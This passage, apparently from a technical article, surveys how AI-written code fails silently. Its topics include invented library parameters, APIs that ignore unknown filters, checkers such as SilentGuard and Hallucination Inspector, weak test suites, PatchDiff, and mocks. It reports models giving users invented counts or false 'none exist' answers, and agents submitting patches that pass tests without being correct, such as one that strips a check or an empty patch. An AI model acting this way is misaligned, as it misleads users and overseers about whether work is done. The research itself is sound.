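| `TypeError` | 93 | 11.7% |
| Syntax error | 75 | 9.4% |
| Empty answer | 46 | 5.8% |
| `NameError` | 8 | 1.0% |
| Timeout | 3 | 0.4% |
| Other | 38 | 4.8% |

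Attribute and import errors have no separate rows, so they must be among the 38 "other" failures. Even if all of those and all the type errors came from imaginary features, they would make up 131 failures, or 16.4%. The real share is probably lower, since a `TypeError` can come from an ordinary mistake such as adding a number to a string. Most of the syntax errors occurred on DS-1000, where the awkward answer format may be part of the cause.

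These results show that wrong output now accounts for most failures on such tasks, and a type checker can catch little of it. They do not prove that newer models invent fewer library features, because the 131 failures amount to 4.6% of all programs, which lies between GPT-4's rates of about 2% on DS-1000 and 7.5% on BigCodeBench.

Clearer evidence of progress comes from another kind of code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested models on writing the logical statements that a program verifier needs. GPT-4 made syntax, name lookup or type errors in 27% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. However, the verifier's language is much smaller than Python and its libraries, so a model has less to get wrong.

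### Repair makes more code run

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tested whether o3-mini could repair the failed programs when given warnings from Mypy, warnings from Pyright, or no checker output. The table shows the results without a checker for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 2B. Its last two columns give imaginary features as a share of the failed programs.

| Code and benchmark | Ran, before | Ran, after | Correct, before | Correct, after | Imaginary, before | Imaginary, after |
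|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DS-1000 | 76.8% | 85.3% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4, Odex | 57.0% | 67.5% | 35.2% | 43.2% | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4, BigCodeBench | 79.6% | 82.6% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 36.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, DS-1000 | 47.2% | 77.9% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 22.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Odex | 49.4% | 69.4% | 23.5% | 34.6% | 23.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BigCodeBench | 50.6% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 44.9% | 42.7% |

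Repair made many more programs run, but most of the repaired DS-1000 programs were still wrong. For Gemma 2 2B, the share that ran rose by 30.7 percentage points, but the share that was correct rose by only 3.8. So roughly 27 in every 100 programs went from stopping with an error to running and giving a wrong answer. Odex was the exception. Most of its newly running programs were correct for GPT-4, and more than half were correct for Gemma.

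Adding a checker's warnings made little difference for the commercial models and often worsened the small models' results. On DS-1000, 57.8% of Gemma's programs ran after a repair based on Pyright's warnings, compared with 77.9% without them. This may be because a checker that misses the fault gives the repairing model no useful information or directs it to the wrong line.

The paper concludes that repair left the rate of hallucination unchanged, but its figures are more mixed. On DS-1000, imaginary features fell as a share of failures for all six models. On BigCodeBench, the share hardly changed, but the number of failures fell. Gemma had about 22 imaginary features per 100 programs before repair and about 10 afterwards. On Odex, Gemma's share more than doubled. The smaller number of failures can only partly explain this, so some repairs probably replaced another fault with an imaginary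 feature.

All these repairs started from programs that had already failed when someone ran them. A developer who relied on a checker alone would not know which programs to send for repair.

### A grammar built from documentation

The grammar can also prevent invented names while the model writes, as the type constraint did for TypeScript. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built it by using Python's `inspect` module to collect each library's functions and parameters from its documentation, then converting them into rules. After `np.`, for instance, the model can continue only with names in NumPy's documentation.

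The grammar has no memory of earlier lines, so it can apply the rules only where the library's name or usual abbreviation appears. The researchers give this example of a fault it missed:

```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')
```

The grammar missed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, in a call to scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`. The program had imported the class by name, so the call didn't begin with the library's name and the grammar ignored it. The grammar also rejected correct code that used `tf.int32`, a TensorFlow number type missing from the documentation it was based on.

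The researchers tried the constraint on all nine combinations of the three small models and three benchmarks. Imaginary features became less common in six and more common in three. The largest drop was from 22.2% to 18.1% of programs, for Gemma on BigCodeBench, where the share of correct programs rose from 10.0% to 11.5%. For Granite on DS-1000, imaginary features fell from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. Correctness fell in six of the nine, and the number of programs that ran fell in seven. The average time per answer rose from 22 to 35 seconds.

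Part of the reason is that documentation is incomplete, so the grammar blocks some real features. The TypeScript constraint had the same weakness. A model may also have no good alternative when the grammar blocks its first choice. Asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line from an axis to each data point, one model wrote this:

```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

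The paper classifies `use_line_collection` as imaginary. With the grammar, the model passed three real parameters for styling the lines and markers. But it still did not make the plot horizontal, so the answer was wrong with or without the grammar.

### A parameter that used to exist

The `stem` function in Matplotlib, Python's most common plotting library, once had a `use_line_collection` parameter. It made Matplotlib draw all the plot's lines as one object, which is faster. This became the default in version 3.3, according to Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.3.0*. *API Changes for 3.6.0* marked the old, slower setting for removal, and *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists it among the removals. Passing the parameter has raised a `TypeError` since then.

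DS-1000 was built with Matplotlib 3.5.2, in which the model's line runs but draws a vertical plot. Miranda-Pena and colleagues presumably used version 3.8 or later, in which the same line stops the program. The line is therefore a silent failure in 3.5.2 and a fabricated reference in 3.8 or later. Before version 3.0, even a parameter that never existed would have caused no error, because `stem` ignored unknown keywords, according to Matplotlib's *api changes 3.0.0.rst*.

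Human programmers have to keep up with the same changes. *Matplotlib* (Rohlfing, 2025), an update to plotting code on RWTH Aachen University's server, removed the parameter from a function well over a year after the Matplotlib library had dropped it. A model trained on code from before such a change will have seen many examples of the old usage.

A checker's result also depends on the version, because type stubs describe a particular release. The checker would accept the call with stubs for version 3.5 but report it with stubs for version 3.8. The result is useful only if the stubs match the version installed where the program will run.

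### Looking names up in the official documentation

*Hallucination Inspector* checks code against the official specification of a specific Android release. The tool builds a table of every public class, constant and method in that release, including inherited methods. For a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()`, it also looks up the type that `g` returns and checks whether that type has a method `h`. It works on code fragments without compiling the whole project.

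The researchers tested it on 51 updates from old Android functions to new ones, written in Java by the open models Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B. They told the models which new function to use, but the models still had to construct the objects it needed. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand.

| | Qwen2.5 32B | Codestral 22B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid updates, out of 51 | 32 | 36 |
| Of those, with invented names | 26 | 21 |
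| Inspector: precision | 100% | 100% |
| Inspector: recall | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge: precision | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge: recall | 67% | 56% |

The Inspector raised no false alarms, whereas half of GPT-5 mini's warnings about Codestral's code were wrong, though a warning from GPT-5 mini counted as correct only if its explanation was also right. The researchers also tried CodeBLEU, a common measure of how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. One update with an invented name scored almost 0.96 out of 1, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the names in the code exist.

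These results are much better than those of the Python checkers, but the task was easier. Java programmers declare the types of most variables, so the tool can see which class to look up. In Python, it would often have to infer the class first, and this can fail, as it did with the function that returned `Any`. The test also covered only one platform and two models. A Java compiler would report most of these invented names too, so the tool's main advantage is that it can check code that is not yet ready to compile.

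The Inspector does not compare argument types, so it can miss an invented version of a method if a real method has the same name but different parameters. It also missed errors in callbacks, which are functions that a program supplies for Android to call later. In one case, it accepted code that called a real method on a class, although the method works only on an object of that class.

The recall figures cover only invented names. Six of Qwen's invalid updates and 15 of Codestral's contained no invented names and failed for other reasons, such as using a real but wrong method or constant. For example, the Inspector accepts an update that labels music with `CONTENT_TYPE_SPEECH` because Android has a constant of that name. The reported recall is consistent with 19 detections for each model, so the Inspector would have flagged 38 of the 68 invalid updates, or 56%.

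## Arguments and settings that are accepted and ignored

A tool can reject an invented parameter only if it has a complete list of the real ones and enforces it. Many functions, file formats and web services instead accept settings they don't recognize and ignore them. An invented setting then has no effect, and the program uses a default value without reporting an error. This makes the fault hard to notice, although fabricated references are usually the easiest kind to catch.

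### Keyword arguments in Python

The misspelled `digit` in the program that averages readings affected every line of output, but an ignored argument can also stay invisible for months:

```python
def download(address, **options):
    timeout = options.get("timeout", 30)
    retries = options.get("retries", 0)
    return fetch(address, timeout, retries)

page = download(address, timeout=5, max_retries=3)
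```

The function collects its keyword arguments in the dictionary `options` and reads `timeout` and `retries` from it, but never `max_retries`. A model could easily invent that name, since the `requests` library has a setting called `max_retries`. The download works while the connection holds, but if the connection drops for a moment, the program fails immediately instead of trying three more times. A test of a successful download passes whether or not the retry setting is ignored.

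If `download` passed the whole dictionary on to a function with a fixed list of parameters, that function would raise a `TypeError`. So a caller can't tell from the two asterisks alone whether a wrong name will cause an error.

For a long time, type checkers could not help with this. An annotation such as `**options: int` means that every value is a whole number, but it doesn't restrict the names. Magiera (2022), in *PEP 692*, proposed a way to do so, which became part of Python 3.12:

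```python
class Options(TypedDict, total=False):
    timeout: float
    retries: int

def download(address: str, **options: Unpack[Options]):
    ...
```

`Options` describes a dictionary with two optional keys, and `Unpack` applies that description to the keyword arguments. A type checker now reports `max_retries=3` as an error, but Python still accepts it because the annotation has no effect at runtime.

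The checker can also miss a wrong name if the caller passes the options from a dictionary, as in `download(address, **settings)`. If `settings` has no declared type, the standard leaves the behavior up to each type checker. Even a dictionary with a declared type may contain additional keys. In an example by Magiera, a `Dog` dictionary with a name and a breed is assigned to a variable of type `Animal`, which requires only a name. The checker accepts a call that passes this variable to a function expecting an animal's keywords, and the function ignores the breed.

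Library authors have to write these descriptions, and some find the notation awkward. *Precise typing of kwargs but without a TypedDict*, a post on Python's discussion forum, complains that authors have to copy a function's parameters by hand and that no type checker warns them if they miss one. A user objected in the same forum's discussion of *PEP 692* that the notation allows only names fixed in advance, whereas many functions require certain named arguments and accept any others.

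It is more reliable to name the parameters in the function, as in `def download(address, *, timeout=30, retries=0)`. Python then raises a `TypeError` if a caller passes `max_retries`, even without a type checker. Magiera recommends this for new code if every argument is required or has a default value, and for public functions whenever possible. But the library's author makes this choice, not the programmer who calls the function.

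### Option objects in JavaScript

TypeScript catches some of the unknown options that JavaScript ignores, through an *excess property check*. The following code adapts an example from TypeScript's *Interfaces*, a page in the language's official handbook that a newer one has since replaced:

```typescript
interface SquareConfig {
  color?: string;
  width?: number;
}

function createSquare(config: SquareConfig) {
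  return {
    color: config.color || "red",
    area: config.width ? config.width * config.width : 20,
  };
}

createSquare({ colour: "blue", width: 100 });

const options = { colour: "blue", width: 100 };
createSquare(options);
```

Both calls use the British spelling `colour`, which the function ignores, so both would produce a red square. The compiler reports an error in the first call but accepts the second.

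Both calls are correct under TypeScript's ordinary rules, because an object may have more properties than a type requires. As an exception, the check reports an extra property in an object written directly in the call, where it is probably a mistake. A programmer or coding agent that tidies the first call by moving its options into a variable therefore removes the compiler error without fixing the mistake.

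The variable avoids the check only if it shares at least one property with the expected type. If `options` contained only `colour`, the compiler would report that the two have no properties in common. A cast, `as SquareConfig`, also avoids the check. TypeScript's *suppressExcessPropertyErrors* describes a setting that turns the check off for a whole project. The setting was meant to ease the move to version 1.6, which introduced the stricter rule, and the page advises against using it in modern code.

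Flow, another type checker for JavaScript, is stricter. According to Flow's *Objects*, its object types reject extra properties by default, and a programmer has to add three dots to a type to allow them.

### Configuration files and JSON

Like the Python function, a program that reads `max_retries = 3` from a configuration file may ignore the setting because it looks up `retries`, finds nothing and uses the default. A type checker is even less help with this because it doesn't read the file.

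Programs differ in how they treat unknown settings. OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, stops with an error if its configuration file contains an unknown option, unless the user has listed that option under `IgnoreUnknown`. Git, which tracks changes to code, accepts any well-formed setting name, partly because other tools store their own settings in its configuration files.

JSON decoders, which turn JSON text into a program's own objects, often drop unknown fields too. Suppose a weather station sends `{"sensor": "roof", "offset": -0.5}`, but a model writes a program that names the second field `calibration_offset` and gives it a default of 0. Pydantic, a Python library that checks incoming data, drops `offset` by default and uses 0, so every reading from the roof is half a degree too high. If the field had no default value, Pydantic would report it as missing. The decoder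 in Go's standard library would not, because it leaves missing numbers at zero.

Both have an option that causes an error for any field that the class or struct doesn't define. In Pydantic it is `extra="forbid"`, and in Go's decoder it is the `DisallowUnknownFields` method. Either would reject the weather station's message and reveal the invented field name. Pydantic's "strict mode" is a different setting, which stops the library from converting values, such as the text "20" into a number.

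Programmers have to turn on the Pydantic and Go options that reject unknown fields. Pydantic's option applies to one class, so a class nested inside it may still drop unknown fields. Go's applies only to structs, and it doesn't report missing fields.

### Why designers accept unknown names

Leniency lets older and newer programs work together. If the weather station also starts sending the humidity, a strict program rejects every message until somebody updates the program, while a lenient one keeps working. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to make their programs strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept, and many designers have followed that advice.

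In Python, `**options` also saves programmers from repeating the same list of arguments in each function. Magiera gives the example of a public function that calls several helpers with the same keyword arguments. The syntax is also useful for optional arguments with no natural default, for example where `None` is a meaningful value.

These reasons apply more strongly to data a program receives than to instructions it sends. A program can skip a new humidity field without losing anything it needed before, but a server that skips a filter returns unfiltered results. HTTP, the web's protocol, has a standard way to request strict handling, but a server may ignore that request too.

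### Web services that answer a different question

A program uses a web API by sending a request to a server. The request contains filters as text, so the compiler cannot check their names. The server's reply starts with a status code, and 200 means success. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of successful replies with wrong content, such as a medical search tool that returned papers from 2024 when the request was for 2020.

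*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how often 15 public research APIs ignore an invented filter. Each API received an unfiltered query, a correct filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200. For example, NCBI's gene database takes `human[orgn]` inside the search text and ignores a separate filter such as `organism=human`, so the test query returned 37,885 genes instead of 1,567.

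The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. iNaturalist, which collects sightings of plants and animals, returned 18,185 records instead of 11,212. This smaller error may be harder to notice because both numbers look reasonable.

The other five APIs rejected unknown names with an error, so strict handling is possible for large public services. Dip and colleagues also found three APIs that ignored a misspelled value, such as a bad date, and six that returned fewer records per page than requested without reporting it. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one of these three faults.

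*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial APIs, focusing on wrong values. It sent four queries to a service that searches for people by seniority and company size, and each returned status 200.

| Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | No filter | 160,884 |

The second query returned zero because the service has no category called `vice_president`, not because companies of this size have no vice presidents. In the third query, the hyphen made the service ignore the range, so the number matches the query with no size filter.

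No single reply reveals such a fault, so Li and colleagues compared three kinds of call for each parameter.

1. The base call leaves the parameter out. The researchers sent it twice to see how much the results changed by themselves.
2. The valid call adds the parameter with a correct value.
3. The altered call uses a value that a model might plausibly write instead, such as a synonym or another format.

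They compared the number of results and the first five records. If the altered call gives the same result as the valid call, the server interpreted the value correctly. If it gives the same result as the base call, the server ignored the value. For company size, the base and altered calls both returned 160,884 results, while the valid call returned 28,417. An altered call that finds nothing when the valid call found something is also a silent failure.

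The test works only if the valid value changes the result. It did not for 42 of the 135 parameters, so the researchers excluded them. The server may always ignore some of these, so the test probably underestimates the problem. The researchers excluded another 22 because the server rejected the value they had assumed to be valid.

For the remaining 71 parameters, from 27 companies, the outcome depended on where the API's author had listed the permitted values. When they were in the *schema*, a machine-readable description of the API, a wrong value caused an error in all 111 cases. When they were only in a sentence for human readers, a wrong value failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. These figures exclude values that the server interpreted correctly.

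Li and colleagues sent all their requests through Monid, a platform that gives access to many APIs and checks each request against the schema. Monid's own check produced 110 of the 111 errors, before the requests reached the companies that run the APIs. The perfect score therefore mainly shows that a program that enforces a list of allowed values rejects values outside it. The 44 silent failures are better evidence of what the companies' servers do, because those requests reached them.

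Monid's check was also less reliable for invented parameter names. When the researchers sent an undeclared parameter to five APIs through the platform, one rejected it and four ignored it.

Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions to see how common the problem might be elsewhere. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that a machine could check, and 7.5% had a list of permitted values. Many parameters, such as a person's name, have no fixed list or format, so the other 84.8% aren't necessarily faulty. Only 0.3% of parameters had a list of values stated only in prose, not in the schema, and 1.6% had a format stated only in prose. However, 40.1% of the API descriptions contained at least one such constraint.

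### Whether the model or the interface is at fault

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks for the people-search service. The `department` parameter accepts 18 terms, but its description gives only one, as an example ("e.g. 'executive'"). Models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the schema, models did so in none of 89 attempts. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts, even without a list in the schema.

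The models rarely recovered from the empty result. In 94 runs that ended with no results, they tried another value only 11 times and never found one that worked. To find people in information security, for example, they tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`. The models told the user that no such people existed in 41% of the 94 runs and gave an invented figure in 12%.

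The paper attributes the silent failure to the interface and states that it "is not hallucination". The results support this, since all 12 models failed in the same way and a change to the schema fixed the problem for all of them. A human programmer given the same description would also have had to guess.

But other results from the same study depend heavily on the model. When the researchers exposed all 20 of the service's parameters, two models always filled in a parameter whose value they could not know, while five others never did so in 72 calls. One model put an asterisk in every field, inventing a wildcard that the service does not have. The interface alone can't explain why some models do this and others don't. The invented figures in the final answers are hallucinations by almost any definition.

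The model's guess and the server's failure to report it are separate faults. A model that writes `engineering` with no basis for treating it as an accepted term makes an error close to fabricated semantics. The server then hides the error by returning an empty list. Li and colleagues are right that an API's author can fix both faults by listing the accepted terms in the schema, but this doesn't show that the model had no part in the failure.

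The researchers also have an interest in the answer because they are affiliated with Monid. They disclose this and argue that the findings embarrass the companies behind the APIs more than they favour the platform. That is only partly true, because Monid's check produced the clear errors, which is a reason to use such a platform. But the survey of public API descriptions does not depend on Monid, and the finding about undeclared parameters reflects badly on Monid. The researchers also published an identifier for every call, although looking one up means relying on Monid's records.

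Documentation that presents an incomplete list of values as complete can cause a different problem. A car-sales API described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings. The three-call test can't detect this, because `used` is a valid value and the server applied it correctly.

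### Finding an ignored filter by counting

Dip and colleagues developed SilentGuard, which tests an API's responses while an agent is working. It checks for a relation that must hold between the responses to related requests, an approach software engineers call *metamorphic testing*. Like the three-call test, it doesn't use a known correct answer.

For a query with two conditions, A and B, the relation is

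N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of records that the API reports. Every record that meets A either meets B or doesn't, so the two groups must add up to the total. Suppose that 120 records match A and 45 of those also match B. The table shows what happens with a correct API and four faulty ones.

| Behaviour of the API | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
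| Correct | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Treats "not B" as B | 45 | 45 | 90 | 120 | Fails, although 45 is right |
| Counts 7 records that only resemble B | 52 | 68 | 120 | 120 | Passes, although 52 is wrong |

If the API ignores B, the check gives 120 + 120 instead of the expected 120. This shows that 120 is not a reliable answer to the original question, but not that the right answer is 45.

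The last two rows show the check's weaknesses. It can raise a false alarm if the API mishandles the extra queries, and it misses any fault that keeps the sum intact. For instance, an API that matches values starting with "tumor" instead of the exact word would count some records wrongly but consistently. The relation can also fail for a correct API if some records have no value for B, because those may match neither query, or if the total changes between queries. The relation held for all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is a small sample.

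SilentGuard repeats the check for each condition, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries. If a result fails the check, the harness resends the request. If it fails a second time, the harness removes the count from the reply before the model receives it. The harness also rejects any final answer that contains an unchecked count.

### Warning a model and withholding the result

Dip and colleagues tested this on a catalogue of 400 artificial records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions while the catalogue's server had one of six faults, such as ignoring the last filter. The table shows average results for seven openly available models.

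| Method | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A warning that the count had failed the check made almost no difference by itself. Agents that received an earlier version of the warning still reported the count in 64.4% of runs, and some of their answers mentioned the warning. Letting agents leave the question open helped much more, but the share of wrong answers then ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, that share was below 4% for every model.

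Detection also depended on the extra queries. When a second model judged each reply without their results, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, even though the harness blocked every result the model considered suspicious. When the model also saw the query results, 6.1% were wrong. A wrong count looks like any other number, so a judge that sees only the count has little evidence of an error.

Newer commercial models had the same problem. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of the faulty runs. A warning reduced this to 11.3%, but the related models Terra and Luna still gave wrong counts in 53.9% and 63.2% of them. SilentGuard reduced the rate for all three models to between 0% and 1.4%. Telling the models to run the check themselves also prevented most wrong answers, but they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92.1%.

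SilentGuard leaves some questions unanswered. When a fault was present, agents using it gave no number in 95.8% of runs. In practice only some requests would meet a fault, so Dip and colleagues also calculated the results for a mixture in which a quarter do. Agents without a check would answer about 90 of 100 questions, 22 of them wrongly. With SilentGuard, they would answer about 67 and get two wrong. Correct answers would fall only from about 68 to 64, so most of the lost answers would have been wrong.

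That calculation assumes that the check can detect the faults. On six other types of fault, which the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

On real services, checking each parameter name against the API's published list reduced wrong answers about as much as SilentGuard did. Agents received documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name changed, so the error came from the documentation and not from the model's memory, but an invented name would have the same effect on the server. Without a check, 89.8% of the answers from the seven open models were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and the name check reduced it to 21.0%. The name check also raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably because its error message often included the real name and the agent could try again.

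Checking names against a list does not catch a wrong value given under a correct name. In another test, the documentation gave a wrong date format for iNaturalist, which ignores dates it cannot read. When only names were checked, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also repeated the query with a different date to see whether the count changed, which reduced wrong answers to 20.0%. However, only 2.9% of answers were correct, and the agents gave no number in the remaining 77.1%.

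## What a passing test suite shows

Tests are the main automatic check for faults that raise no error, because they compare a program's output with an expected one. But a test suite, the collection of tests for a program, tries only a few of the possible inputs. The expected outputs may also be wrong in the same way as the code.

### The chance of missing a fault

If a fault affects a share *q* of a program's inputs, a test on a randomly drawn input misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *k* such independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

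| Share of inputs affected | Missed by 3 tests | Missed by 8 tests | Missed by 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 90% | 2,995 |

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MBPP has three tests per problem and HumanEval about eight. A program that fails on 31% of its inputs has about a 5% chance of passing eight random tests. EvalPlus, which uses about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, lowered pass rates by 15%.

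A good tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number, and one such test can find a fault that random inputs would almost never reveal. But testers also choose inputs that resemble each other. Testing the `rstrip` function on `report.csv`, `export.csv` and `budget.csv` is in effect running one test three times, because all three names end in t before the extension.

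Ma and colleagues describe this overlap with an effective number of tests, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between the tests' chances of finding a fault. With a correlation of 0.05, 299 tests are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Their chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of inputs is about 17%, compared with 95% for 299 independent tests. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 20 here.

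The formula is an approximation, but the researchers observed the levelling off that it predicts. They collected 1,840 programming-contest problems, each with an average of 37 wrong solutions written by human contestants, and tested these solutions on randomly generated inputs. The share of wrong solutions that the tests caught stopped rising well before it reached 100%. Some faults probably appear only on inputs that the generator almost never produces.

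They also took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which has its own tests. LeetCode's tests revealed errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

### Line coverage and mutation testing

Nobody knows *q* for a fault they haven't found, so programmers judge a test suite by indirect measures. The most common is *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The following function should charge 15 for parcels of 20 kilograms or more, and 5 for lighter ones:

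```python
def postage(kilograms):
    if kilograms > 20:
        return 15
    return 5

assert postage(30) == 15
assert postage(2) == 5
```

The two tests pass and run every line, so coverage is 100%. But the comparison should be `>=`, so the function charges 5 instead of 15 for a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms. Coverage shows that a line ran, not that it works for other values. It doesn't even show that a test checked the result, since calling the function twice without any assertion would also give 100%. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the price list had a third rate for parcels over 50 kilograms and the function left it out, coverage would still be 100%.

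*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests check results. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. In the example, a mutant that returns 16 instead of 15 fails the first test. A mutant that uses `>=` passes both tests, which shows that neither checks a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms.

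In this case the surviving mutant is the correct program. If a programmer or model writes the missing test by running the original function and recording its output, the test will be `assert postage(20) == 5`. Adding it raises the mutation score but makes the suite reject the correct program. Mutation testing measures how thoroughly the tests check the code's current behavior, which helps only if the code is right. It is also of little use for finding missing rules, since a small change to existing code rarely resembles adding one.

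*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds this problem in tests that models write. When models wrote tests from correct code, higher coverage correlated moderately, or for some measures strongly, with catching more bugs. When they wrote tests from faulty code, coverage no longer reliably indicated how well a suite caught bugs. In one example, the model mistook the fault for intended behaviour, so its test expected "false" where the test written from the correct code expected "true".

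### Patches that pass but behave differently

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests written by the project's developers. Researchers call a patch that passes these tests a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct.

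Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed each issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the human fix passed.

Even a full test suite leaves some behavior untested, so PatchDiff searches for inputs on which a model's patch and the human fix behave differently.

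1. PatchDiff applies the two patches to separate copies of the project, runs the existing tests and records which functions call the changed code.
2. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, starting with the shortest chains of calls.
3. For each function, it gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the relevant code, and instructs it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
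4. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it.
5. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6%). Targeting differences helped. On 133 patches where Wang and colleagues could also try two general test generators, PatchDiff found differences in 56 and the general generators found none.

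In one case, the algebra library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the message and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the error by creating such a point.

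A patch that gives a different result may still be correct, because the report may leave the choice open. The researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They could not decide on the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed all the developers' tests. Eleven of the 22 broke something unrelated to the report, and six fixed only part of the problem.

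One of the wrong patches catches an exception called `SympifyError`, a name the code had not defined. Python looks up the name only when an exception reaches that handler, and the tests never caused one.

The paper gives two figures for how much such patches inflate the agents' scores, 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the body. The larger figure fits the data. If the 77 inspected patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 divergent patches are wrong. PatchDiff found no difference in another 23 patches that failed the full developer suite, which brings the number of wrong patches to about 97, or 11% of the plausible patches. The agents had solved 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11% of that is 6.4 points (6.5 without rounding the counts). If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

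PatchDiff needs a correct human fix for comparison, so it can check a benchmark but not a new patch for an unsolved problem. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared 212 model-written changes with the human versions by hand, and also found wrong code that had passed its test suite. Some models had returned an empty patch, which passes any suite that has no test for the requested change.

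### What the projects' maintainers would accept

Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, apply a stricter standard than the tests. In a review published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects assessed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so reviewers are inconsistent enough that nobody should expect an agent to reach 100%.

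To allow for this, the review divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. An agent whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers also rejected working patches that were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the gap is not a count of hallucinations. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the review was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better.

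### Mock objects accept invented methods

Test authors often replace part of a program when the real component is slow, costs money or needs a network, and the replacement can hide a fault. In Python, the usual replacement is a *mock*, an object that records how the program uses it and returns whatever the test's author has chosen. By default, a mock accepts a call to any method, so a test can pass even when the code calls a method that the real component doesn't have.

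```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

class Store:
    def upload(self, name, data):
        ...

def save_report(store, text):
    store.upload_text("report.txt", text)

def test_save_report():
    store = Mock()
    save_report(store, "All sensors normal")
    store.upload_text.assert_called_once()
```

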